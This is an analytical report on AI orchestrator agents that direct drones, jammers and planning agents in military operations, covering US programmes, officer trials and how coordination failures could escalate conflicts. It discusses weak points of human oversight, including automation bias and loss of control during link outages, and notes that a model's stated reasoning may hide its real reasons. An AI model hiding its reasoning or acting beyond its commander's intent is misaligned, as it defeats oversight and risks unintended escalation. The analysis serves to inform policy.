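# Military AI systems led by an orchestrator agent: coordination failure and the risk of escalation

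## How an orchestrator directs other agents in a military operation

An orchestrator is an AI program that holds the overall plan for a job, divides the job into tasks, assigns them to other AI programs and combines the results. Software companies use orchestrators for research and programming. Armed forces are now building them to plan operations and to direct sensors, drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Little about the military versions is public, so most of what outsiders can learn about how orchestrators work comes from civilian systems, which their builders have described in some detail.

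The orchestrator and the programs under it are all agents. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools, with little supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text in reply to text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. At each step, the program takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons about both, makes a plan and picks an action from it. It then performs the action through an external tool, stores the outcome in memory and starts again. The tool might be a search engine for an office agent, or a camera or a drone's autopilot for a military one.

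*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) compares the arrangement to hiring an estate agent, who works towards the client's goal within the authority the client has granted. Deciding how much authority to grant is harder.

### An invented example: watching a strait

Two states dispute a narrow strait, and one of them monitors it with five agents. A human commander tells the orchestrator to track every naval vessel in the strait for the next week, stay out of the other side's waters and airspace, and avoid a clash. The other four agents are subordinate agents, meaning agents or vehicles that receive tasks from the orchestrator and report back to it.

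- The reconnaissance agent flies surveillance drones and steers uncrewed boats.
- The jamming agent controls transmitters that can drown out radar and radio.
- The supply agent keeps track of fuel, batteries and repairs.
- The strike-options agent works out how each vessel could be attacked, with which weapon and at what risk to bystanders. It cannot launch anything.

The commander must approve any use of force.

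The agents are arranged in a tree, with the orchestrator at the root. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such designs, says this structure provides a clear chain of command, gives the orchestrator a global view, and lets builders add agents lower down without overloading the orchestrator. Here the reconnaissance agent takes direction from the orchestrator and directs the drones and boats below it.

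### The working cycle

The cycle begins with a goal. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes business systems in which a planning unit works out which tasks the goal requires and in what order, while a policy unit attaches the rules for each task. In the strait, the planning unit would issue the task "photograph every vessel leaving the northern harbour", and the policy unit would attach the rule "no drone may cross the line of territorial waters".

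Next the orchestrator assigns the tasks. The research system *AOrchestra* (2026) gives each subagent an instruction with criteria for success, selected background information, a set of tools, and a language model to run on. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) shows why the instruction matters. The company's lead agent at first gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task. An order to "watch the northern approach" could fail in the same way if two drones circled the same ferry and none watched the south.

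When the reports come in, the orchestrator compares them with the plan. In *Surfer 2* (2025), a system that operates computers on a user's behalf, the orchestrator keeps in memory the objective, the current plan, the progress on each part, its past exchanges with its subordinate and the latest images of the screen. It updates the plan after each report and, if a task has failed, adds a way round the failure. The lead agent in *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study of how much each member contributes to a team of agents, works in rounds. In each round it reads everything its workers have found, sends them short messages, and decides whether the team has enough evidence to stop. If the lead agent's plan is malformed, the software gives each worker a generic task instead. This keeps an experiment running, but in the strait a generic order such as "patrol your sector" might lack the commander's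 limits.

In the last step, the orchestrator presents its result or acts on it. A civilian research system presents a written answer, while a military one can give a human staff a course of action, one of the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Ustun, 2025) describes a system that presents its results, built at the University of Southern California with experts from the US Army University. Its orchestrator delegates tasks such as map analysis and predicting unit movements to helper agents, then assembles their work into operations orders for training exercises. An orchestrator with more authority would send its plan directly to the vehicles.

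Orchestrators also differ in how much they improvise, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) places them on a continuum. A fixed workflow, at one end, adapts only through preset triggers, for example by adding agents when the load rises. Towards the other end, a language model uses its own reasoning to split tasks, create new agents and reroute work, so it can respond to situations its designers didn't foresee. That flexibility is much of the appeal for a force that expects surprises, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every order the system might give.

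### What each level knows

Orchestrators rely on subordinate agents to read raw material and summarize it, because a language model has a limited working memory, called its context, and its answers can get worse as the context fills. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a customer-service example in which a subordinate agent reduces a record of more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to between 50 and 100 before passing it to the main agent.

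Little is lost when a subordinate agent summarizes a lookup of someone's order, but in the strait the loss could be serious. Suppose a drone films a patrol boat as it slows down, lowers a dinghy and pulls a man from the water. The reconnaissance agent reports "patrol boat stationary, small craft deployed". The report is accurate but omits the rescue, so the orchestrator may plan around a boarding party. The lead agents in *AOrchestra* and *Agents that Matter* depend completely on their subordinates, because they have no tools for acting on the outside world themselves. The commander reads the orchestrator's summary of the subordinates' summaries, and so is even further removed from the footage unless someone opens the video.

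Information is also lost as instructions pass down to the agents. The orchestrator may tell the jamming agent to suppress a certain radar for ten minutes without mentioning that diplomats from both states are meeting that afternoon, or that a friendly drone uses a neighbouring frequency. The agent cannot always learn these facts from its peers. In the centralised version of *Agents that Matter*, the workers cannot communicate with one another, though in a hybrid version they receive each other's findings between rounds. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent also had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime.

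Anthropic compares repeated handoffs of work between agents to the children's game of telephone, because the message degrades each time. It advises splitting work only where the parts need little knowledge of each other, and leaving work that needs constant synchronising with one agent. Reconnaissance, jamming and strike planning in a single strait are hard to split this way, since each changes the conditions for the others. The advice comes from office work and software, and better models may write better summaries, but a model still cannot pass on details it has dropped.

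### A human staff, a swarm or a single agent

A human staff also divides labour and summarises. It copes with the resulting gaps partly through commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation must achieve and within what limits, which subordinates use when their orders no longer fit the situation. NATO bases its philosophy of mission command on this idea, calling for "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who thought of intent as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's purpose and the superior lets the subordinate decide how. Boyd thought much of the method's strength came from what the two don't need to say to each other.

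A designer can easily copy the commander's intent into every subordinate agent's instructions. But an officer draws on years of shared training to fill the gaps in such a statement, and a force would have to test whether an agent would fill them in the same way. Human staffs, however, are slow. Rickli and Knappe put the traditional military decision cycle at 24 to 72 hours, and the vessels in the strait would have moved long before it ended.

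A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves, without a central agent holding the plan. Losing one machine cannot leave the swarm without a leader, and one mistaken plan cannot misdirect all of it, although a fault in the rules that all the machines share could. But no machine has the overall picture, and they must agree on who does what. Rickli and Knappe list communicating under jamming and avoiding friendly fire among the unsolved problems. As of April 2026, they knew of no documented combat attack by a swarm that made its own tactical and targeting decisions. Many displays described as swarms have one operator in charge of many drones, which is closer to a tree.

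The remaining alternative is a single agent that does everything. It loses no information in handoffs and uses fewer tokens. Anthropic found that a team of agents typically uses three to ten times as many for the same task. The company has also seen customers spend months building elaborate teams, then find that better instructions to one agent worked equally well. A single agent has difficulty when its context fills up or when it must choose among about twenty or more tools. Ustun argues that, when drafting operations orders, no single agent can manage terrain, timing, tactics and doctrine together and keep the expertise each one needs.

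The best-known figure in favour of orchestration comes from Anthropic's internal test of research questions, in which a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent. The company reports that such teams do especially well on questions that can be pursued in several independent directions at once, such as finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an American stock index. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance, which suggests that a good part of the team's advantage comes from using more computation. The models also date from 2025. The result supports orchestration for wide searches, which the surveillance half of the strait mission resembles, but it is weak evidence for the other half, where the agents' actions interfere with one another.

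### Three degrees of authority

The danger of a bad plan depends on what the orchestrator is allowed to do with it. With the least authority, it proposes plans, and people turn them into orders. With more authority, it tasks sensors and vehicles without a human approving each decision. With the most authority, it releases weapons. The system that Ustun describes has the least authority, and its builders still vary the supervision by task. For some tasks, the agents offer options from which a human selects. For others, they draft a document for approval. They write routine text largely on their own, subject to review.

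In the strait example, the orchestrator may propose actions and assign tasks to other agents, but only the commander may release weapons. Jamming falls between tasking and weapons release because it destroys nothing but acts directly on the other side's forces. Under the standing orders, it counts as ordinary tasking, so the orchestrator can order it without asking the commander.

The lowest degree also carries risks. Under time pressure, operators often follow a machine's recommendation without examining it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats this tendency, known as automation bias, as blurring the line between supporting a decision and automating it. A commander who has ninety seconds to choose among three strike options, all drawn up by the system, has less control over weapons in practice than their formal authority implies.

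### Coordination failure and escalation

A coordination failure occurs when agents that share a goal produce a bad joint result because of how they divide work, communicate or check each other. In the strait, the reconnaissance agent sends a drone to follow a patrol boat into an area where the jamming agent is operating, and the drone loses its radio link. Both agents have done what they were told. Because the orchestrator assigned both tasks, it is in principle well placed to prevent this, but only if its plan records the drone's radio frequency.

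The effects of a failure can range from the loss of a drone to a change in the conflict itself. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008) at the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides' thresholds may differ. During NATO's 1995 bombing campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced that weapon in the conflict before, saw its use as a major escalation. An orchestrator makes the same kind of choice when it matches a tool to a task.

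Morgan and colleagues separate three mechanisms:

- **Deliberate escalation** is a step whose author knows that it will or could raise the stakes and takes it anyway. The commander approves a strike on a coastal radar station, expecting the shock to make the other side withdraw.
- **Inadvertent escalation** is a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. The commander has the same radar jammed for ten minutes to protect a drone, and the other side takes its sudden blindness for the opening of an attack.
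- **Accidental escalation** comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. A drone with a faulty position fix crosses into the other side's airspace, on a route that the orchestrator had planned to stay outside it, and the other side shoots it down.

Threats and assurances can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, which calls for better knowledge of the opponent's thresholds. Preventing accidents calls for reliable equipment, clear rules and training. One kind of escalation can also set off another. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

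Delegating decisions to an orchestrator makes it harder to tell whether an escalation is accidental. Suppose the orchestrator itself orders ten minutes of radar jamming, as its standing orders allow. The commander authorised jamming in general but never considered whether to jam this particular radar that afternoon. Morgan and colleagues count escalation as accidental when forces act on purpose but have misunderstood what their leaders want. The label would therefore depend on whether the orchestrator misread the commander's intent or followed it correctly with a bad result. The opponent could not tell which had happened, because it would see only that its radar had stopped working.

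Escalation can also build up from steps that look harmless individually. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Escalation*, give the example of General Douglas MacArthur's advance through North Korea towards the Chinese border in 1950, which ended with China entering the war. An orchestrator issues small taskings all day, such as moving a drone slightly closer or extending a period of jamming, and it may never ask the commander to decide on any of them.

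Two questions remain about having one agent direct the others in a military operation. The first is whether this structure makes failures more likely or more widespread than they would be under a human staff, a swarm or a single agent working alone. The second is whether it makes a crisis harder to contain.

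## Programmes under way and trials with military staffs

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which announces many of its programmes and has published some results of trials with officers. The announcements describe what a system should do but rarely how well it does it. They also use words such as "orchestrator" and "swarm" loosely, so it helps to check whether each system's software holds a plan and divides it among machines, or only relays one person's orders to many of them. It also helps to check whether the software is allowed to propose plans, direct vehicles or release weapons.

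### Systems that propose plans

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched the Agent Network project in June 2026. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. The department's AI office leads the project with the regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on command software from Palantir, whose work also underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects. Lumbra, a newer company, contributes technology for orchestrating agents.

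According to the department, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. That would give it the lowest degree of authority. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes a wider scope in its list of projects, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and judging the result. The two descriptions are compatible if a person approves each strike. But agents that scan everything and present a few options have already done some of the selecting, because the commander chooses only among those options.

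The announcement does not specify how the agents divide their work. Lumbra's role suggests that one program directs the others, but an "interoperable network of AI agents" could also be a set of tools that each report separately to the staff. The department promised rigorous testing but gave no results.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced an older project, Thunderforge, in March 2025 and chose Scale AI to lead it. Its agents are meant to help the Pacific and European commands draft plans and test them in simulations and wargames, while officers decide what to do with the output. Thunderforge is closer to a planning staff's ordinary work than Agent Network is. Its announcement likewise stated aims but gave no measurements.

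### Systems that direct vehicles

A mistake is harder to stop when an orchestrator commands vehicles than when it drafts documents for a staff to review, because vehicles begin to carry out an order as soon as they receive it. The clearest public example of an orchestrator for vehicles is a prize contest that the Defense Innovation Unit opened on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for uncrewed systems. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes an offer of up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Companies had until 25 January to apply. Those selected go through increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they cannot complete one.

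The Pentagon is short of people as well as drones, which is why it wants this software. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* notes that commanders cannot spare a soldier for every drone. Earlier naval events used many machines, but software did little of the planning. In one, about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and in another, drones flew choreographed routines.

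Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes two sample commands for the orchestrator from the guidance for companies. One tells five craft to form up "in echelon left", a diagonal line. Software that could do only this would be a translator, since the human has already made the plan. The other tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This leaves the software to judge what counts as a threat and what to do about it. A system that handles orders like this across several types of vehicle, and revises its plan as reports come in, is an orchestrator in the full sense.

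Its authority would also vary with the quality of the radio link. The guidance requires the software to work over an intermittent connection, and allows for the possibility that it may eventually run with no connection to a remote data centre. Nobody can correct it while the connection is down. The guidance therefore asks for displays that show operators how much contact they actually have, "preventing false assumptions of control". For example, an operator who sees twenty drones moving sensibly on a screen may believe that they are following her latest order when they are still following the previous one.

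Breaking Defense reported a planned timeline of about six months. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department said that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results at the end, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). In the announcement, the department named no entrants and gave no scores, but confirmed that it aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains, such as air and sea.

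Some orchestrators of this kind will handle logistics. In November 2026 Neya Systems won a $5.9 million contract to deliver vehicles that distribute fuel. Its planning software will orchestrate uncrewed boats and ground vehicles fitted with fuel tanks (Seapower Magazine, *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract*, 2026). This software formally has as much authority as software that moves jammers around a strait, but its mistakes would more likely strand a unit than alarm an opponent. The degree of authority alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger.

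### Closer to the use of weapons

A small American test came closer to the highest degree. On 8 January 2026, in the first experiment of a project called Swarm Forge, one leader drone and three expendable attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone would identify the targets and the others would then attack. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

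The accounts differ on whether the software found the targets, which matters more than the number of drones. Auterion says a person chose the tanks and the software worked out which drone would strike each one and when, while the narrator says the software also found the tanks. Either way, one machine directed the others, so the formation had a simple orchestrator, although the word "swarm" in the project's name suggests otherwise. Three simulated tanks, with the targets settled in advance, are also a much easier problem than a strait full of ferries and patrol boats.

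Chinese state media have reported a test in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, far more per operator than in any of the American tests described here. The testers have not described the software, so it is unclear who or what did the planning. The drones might have divided the work among themselves, followed routes that people had drawn up beforehand, or taken tasks from a central program.

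The same interpretation fits most of what is known about Ukraine and Europe. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in a single year, but according to Defense One, those units operate them one at a time. There are exceptions. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian drones running software from the company Swarmer had coordinated the timing of a strike on a Russian position among themselves. These drones formed a swarm without an orchestrator, and people had picked the target. In Germany, the company Helsing markets strike drones that one operator can control as a group. The war in Ukraine has so far produced little public evidence about orchestrating agents.

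The United States is building an organisation to use such systems in large numbers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is a human headquarters under a four-star officer, not an AI system, and requires legislation from Congress. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the first commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) adds that the secretary could delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. One of the memo's two signatories, Max Strasiser, also promoted the orchestrator programme in the November announcement. The command is still writing its job descriptions, and the schedule leaves about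 ten months for anything the contest produces to reach it.

### Officers and software on the same problems

The US Air Force has published the most detailed measurements comparing AI planners with officers. The figures come from the last two of three experiments it ran in Las Vegas in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force writer Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that, after the first experiment, the officer in charge said machine support could sharply reduce decision time and improve decisions.

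In DASH 2, the task was to choose the best available weapon against an already identified target. Seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the Air Force, watched crews do this without help and had two weeks to build tools for it. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools responded in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000 of them.

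Major General Robert Claude described the same experiment less enthusiastically at a conference, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the ten were fully viable. The errors were subtle, such as picking the wrong sensor for the weather. Officers must check every plan carefully to catch such errors, and the published times do not include that checking.

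DASH 3, in September 2025, set a harder task. Officers and other personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain had to draw up whole courses of action, for example to strike a distant target, to move aircraft from a damaged base or to protect a drifting warship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

- The officers typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid.
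- The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans passed the same test.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, also said the tools were up to 90 per cent faster. A fall from 19 minutes to one is nearer 95 per cent, so the two figures probably refer to different tools or problems.

The gap in quality needs more careful interpretation because it compares the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, with the humans as a group, at 48 per cent. Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' usual training and put the participants under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified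 stand-ins for the real networks and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the winning company's developers had reworked all of it, tidying the spreadsheets and translating the text, so that their software could process it. In a real crisis, someone would have to do that work on classified data that kept changing.

Not all of these points count against the software. People in a crisis also face unfamiliar problems and have too little time, and the participants often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best tools retained all of it. DASH 3 is therefore fair evidence that a well-prepared program can beat tired people at drafting plans from a fixed set of facts, but weaker evidence about how it would compare with an experienced staff working on familiar problems.

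It is weaker still as evidence about orchestrators. The Air Force's model for developing an executable plan has 13 steps, and each tool performed only one of them, drafting courses of action. An orchestrator would feed the output of each step into the next, so its reliability would also depend on the handovers. If each of the 13 steps succeeded 97 per cent of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would do so about 67 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a later step can catch an earlier mistake, so this figure is only illustrative.

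Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also reported no hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) in DASH 3, though the title of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates that they had come up in earlier work. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force again saw faster decisions in a related test in mid-2026, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports another DASH round in September. Results elsewhere in the services have been mixed, and *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) found that some early results had not lived up to the hype.

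### Three designs for a staff with agents

DASH tested tools for an existing staff. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, compared three ways to redesign the staff around agents.

In the Networked Staff, each section keeps its function, such as intelligence or supply, and gets its own agent. The agents pass data to one another, and no agent directs them. In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents each run a complete planning cycle, and a human, probably the commander, compares the finished plans. In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers works through a planning agent, which informs operations agents. The operations agents work across the agents for each function and send corrections back up. This design is the closest of the three to an orchestrated team, although people still make the decisions.

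The researchers tested the designs against three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a wave of missile and air strikes, and a landing. They loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, history and theory into Scale AI's Donovan platform, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to identify each design's strengths and weaknesses and score it. Officers with more than ten years' experience then discussed the output in three workshops of about ten officers each. The average scores were as follows.

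| Design | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Overall, as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer rightly conclude that the Adaptive Staff performs best overall, but its three campaign scores average 4.23, not the published 4.39. The published averages in the other two rows are correct. In the landing campaign, the Adaptive Staff scores below the Relational Staff, in which a human arbitrates between rival plans.

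A larger problem is that all 90 scores for each design come from repeated runs of three language models. The differences between designs are statistically significant, but this means only that the models consistently scored some designs higher than others. The same models had also helped to work out the details of the designs. The study states that smaller staffs consistently generated more viable options faster, but no staff of any design carried out a timed planning exercise. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and use them to argue for a multi-year series of wargames with real staffs, which is reasonable for a study of this kind.

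*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the study's page at CSIS, discloses that the Pentagon's AI office supported the study and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells Donovan. These ties matter when weighing the study, but they don't make its argument wrong, and the text includes a point against the staff model it favours. Jensen and Strohmeyer think that in the early days of a blockade, with vague rules of engagement and high political stakes, the humans at the centre of the Relational Staff could stop a local action from growing into a wider conflict. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban missile crisis.

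### The case for orchestrated agents

The strongest argument for these systems is based on the faults of existing staffs. In DASH 3, trained people under pressure produced plans that failed more often than not. Jensen and Strohmeyer add that staffs have grown cumbersome because they keep breaking tasks into smaller ones, each with its own people. A large headquarters is also easier to target, and Chinese doctrine calls for paralysing an enemy's decision-making early. A smaller staff with agents could spread out, move and survive. On this view, an orchestrator should be compared with a crowded command post working through the night, where one section has not heard what another decided an hour ago.

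A structured team of agents could also give the commander more options. In an example from Jensen and Strohmeyer, a commander has one cluster of agents plan the defence of an area while another plans a spoiling attack, and can then have the clusters criticise each other's plans. A human staff rarely has time to develop several complete plans. In the strait, the extra option might be less dangerous, such as moving a drone out of the patrol boat's path instead of jamming the radar that is tracking it.

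Software can also log each instruction, the data behind it and the time it went out, and Jensen and Strohmeyer want audit trails that trace how agents reach their recommendations. After an incident in the strait, investigators could check whether the orchestrator had information about the diplomats' meeting. With a human staff, they would depend on notes and the memories of exhausted officers. A good record might also help during the crisis, if it let a government quickly establish that a drone had strayed by mistake.

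These serious advantages are greatest where agents draft and check, and they shrink as agents gain authority to act. A log records what an agent did and what it had read, but a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves worry about reasoning that human overseers cannot see. A plan that takes one minute instead of 19 gives the commander 18 more minutes to think, call an ally or wait for a clearer picture. But the same study urges American forces to think and act faster than any adversary, and a commander who uses the saved time to move first gains no extra time to think.

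Officers who spend a day arguing over a plan also learn which assumptions it depends on. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that agents put this learning at risk.

### When the plan looked right

Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 show how that knowledge can be lost. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame in a course for officers of the Army's regional headquarters. One team could use Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset. The players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

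The AI's plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The team built on it, and about thirty minutes into play they realised they could not carry it out. Even then, one player said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that this deference delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The plan's flaw resembles the subtle errors General Claude described. DASH graded plans one at a time, whereas this game shows how such a plan can affect the people who receive it. Donovan had the lowest degree of authority and issued no orders. The officers could have rejected its proposal at any moment, but for half an hour none of them saw a reason to. Human approval is a weaker check than it sounds when the person approving has not worked through the problem first.

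In the other exercise, student strategists wrote an American policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought essential. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that generative AI inherently cannot reason about something without precedent. The exercise does not support so broad a conclusion, because the scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students missed it too, and Donovan ran on a model from 2024. It does show that a team and its software can miss the same issue, in which case asking the software for a second opinion adds nothing.

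Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not give the number of players or a score for a team without AI, so readers cannot tell from the article how often such deference occurs. Newer models may also be better at counting fuel and ammunition, but the players' trust in the answers is harder to change and may well increase if the models are right more often.

### What no trial has tested

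None of these trials put an orchestrator in charge of subordinate agents and compared it with a human staff, a swarm or a single agent on the same operation. DASH compared people with tools for one step, CSIS compared designs on paper, and the War College watched officers use a single assistant. Any answer to whether the tree structure itself makes failure more likely therefore has to come from theory and from experiments on civilian agents.

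The measures also leave out the opponent's reaction. A "viable and tactically valid" plan uses available aircraft and weapons and would achieve its aim. A plan to jam the coastal radar in the strait could meet that standard no matter how the other side interpreted it. The only hint of escalation risk in these trials is the aggressive first recommendation in the cyber exercise, and a single recommendation is weak evidence. Researchers have studied escalation more directly in simulated crises.

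The largest gap in the evidence concerns an enemy who tries to make the system fail. In DASH, the organisers supplied a briefing package that people had verified. Telling a model to rely on such a package is a known way to keep it accurate, but an enemy would try to corrupt the package. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect Chinese forces to jam links, insert false intelligence and fake targeting recommendations, and target the few officers who know how to run the agents, perhaps by blackmailing or assassinating them before the fighting starts. These threats are plausible, but the study only had language models reason about them, and nobody attacked a working system to see what it would do.

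The orchestrator contest may provide some evidence, because its entrants must cope with broken links. But bad reception is easier to handle than an opponent who studies the system's habits. Suppose the drones in the strait hold position whenever they lose contact with the orchestrator. After seeing this twice, the other side could jam the link whenever it wanted the drones to stop, and send its boats through the gap. An enemy can exploit the habits of human crews too, but a crew that notices the pattern can change its behaviour the same day. No published trial has measured whether an orchestrator would notice such a pattern.

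## Why an error can spread from the orchestrator to the whole system

The argument that a central agent makes failures more likely or more widespread starts from theory. Engineers have long worked out how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail. Two simple calculations of this kind show what changes when one agent plans for all the others.

### Two calculations

Suppose that watching the strait takes 50 steps, that each step depends on the one before, and that each succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. At 69 steps it drops below half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small improvements in the success rate per step can therefore make much longer tasks feasible. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance doesn't drop below half until step 693.

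Suppose ten subordinate agents each make a mistake on 1 per cent of tasks, independently of one another. At least one of them is wrong on about 9.6 per cent of tasks, but all ten are wrong together on only one task in a hundred billion billion. Now suppose the ten make no mistakes of their own but all follow the plan of one orchestrator, which errs on 1 per cent of tasks. All ten then act on a mistake 1 per cent of the time. The average number of agents in error is the same for both teams, but whenever the second team errs, all ten agents err together.

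Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they depend on the same faulty source. In the strait, the danger is that the other side could mistake such a failure for a deliberate act. From the other shore, one drone straying over the line looks like a fault, but three drones and two boats crossing it within a minute look as if they were ordered to.

As with the Air Force's 13 planning steps, the 60 per cent figure is only a baseline. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on chains of dependent software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of the segments individually, which predicts a success rate of about 35 per cent for a chain of 20, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the grading skipped some intermediate checks in the chains, and part is probably real competence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that long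 tasks tend to go either well or completely wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

### What a check changes

If a second program checks every task, corrects nine errors in ten and never raises a false alarm, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance of completing 50 steps rises from 60 to 95 per cent, and the chance that a bad plan reaches all ten subordinates falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

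That works only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the orchestrator's. Suppose half of the orchestrator's errors come from a faulty map that the checker also uses. The checker approves all of those errors because the plan fits the map. The error rate is then 0.55 per cent, and the chance of completing 50 steps drops back to 76 per cent.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, give exact error rates for a similar case. Nine workers vote yes or no, each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a supervisor adopts the majority view. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 1.96 per cent of the time. If a shared fault occurs in one case in ten and raises each worker's error rate to 80 per cent, the majority's error rate rises to 11.57 per cent. A checker with a 2 per cent error rate that reviewed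 every case would reduce this to 2 per cent. But if the shared fault also makes the checker wrong every time it occurs, the error rate is 11.80 per cent, slightly higher than with no checker.

Agreement among the workers can even be a warning sign. When the shared fault misleads each worker 90 per cent of the time, a unanimous vote is wrong in 24 per cent of cases, about twice the error rate across all votes.

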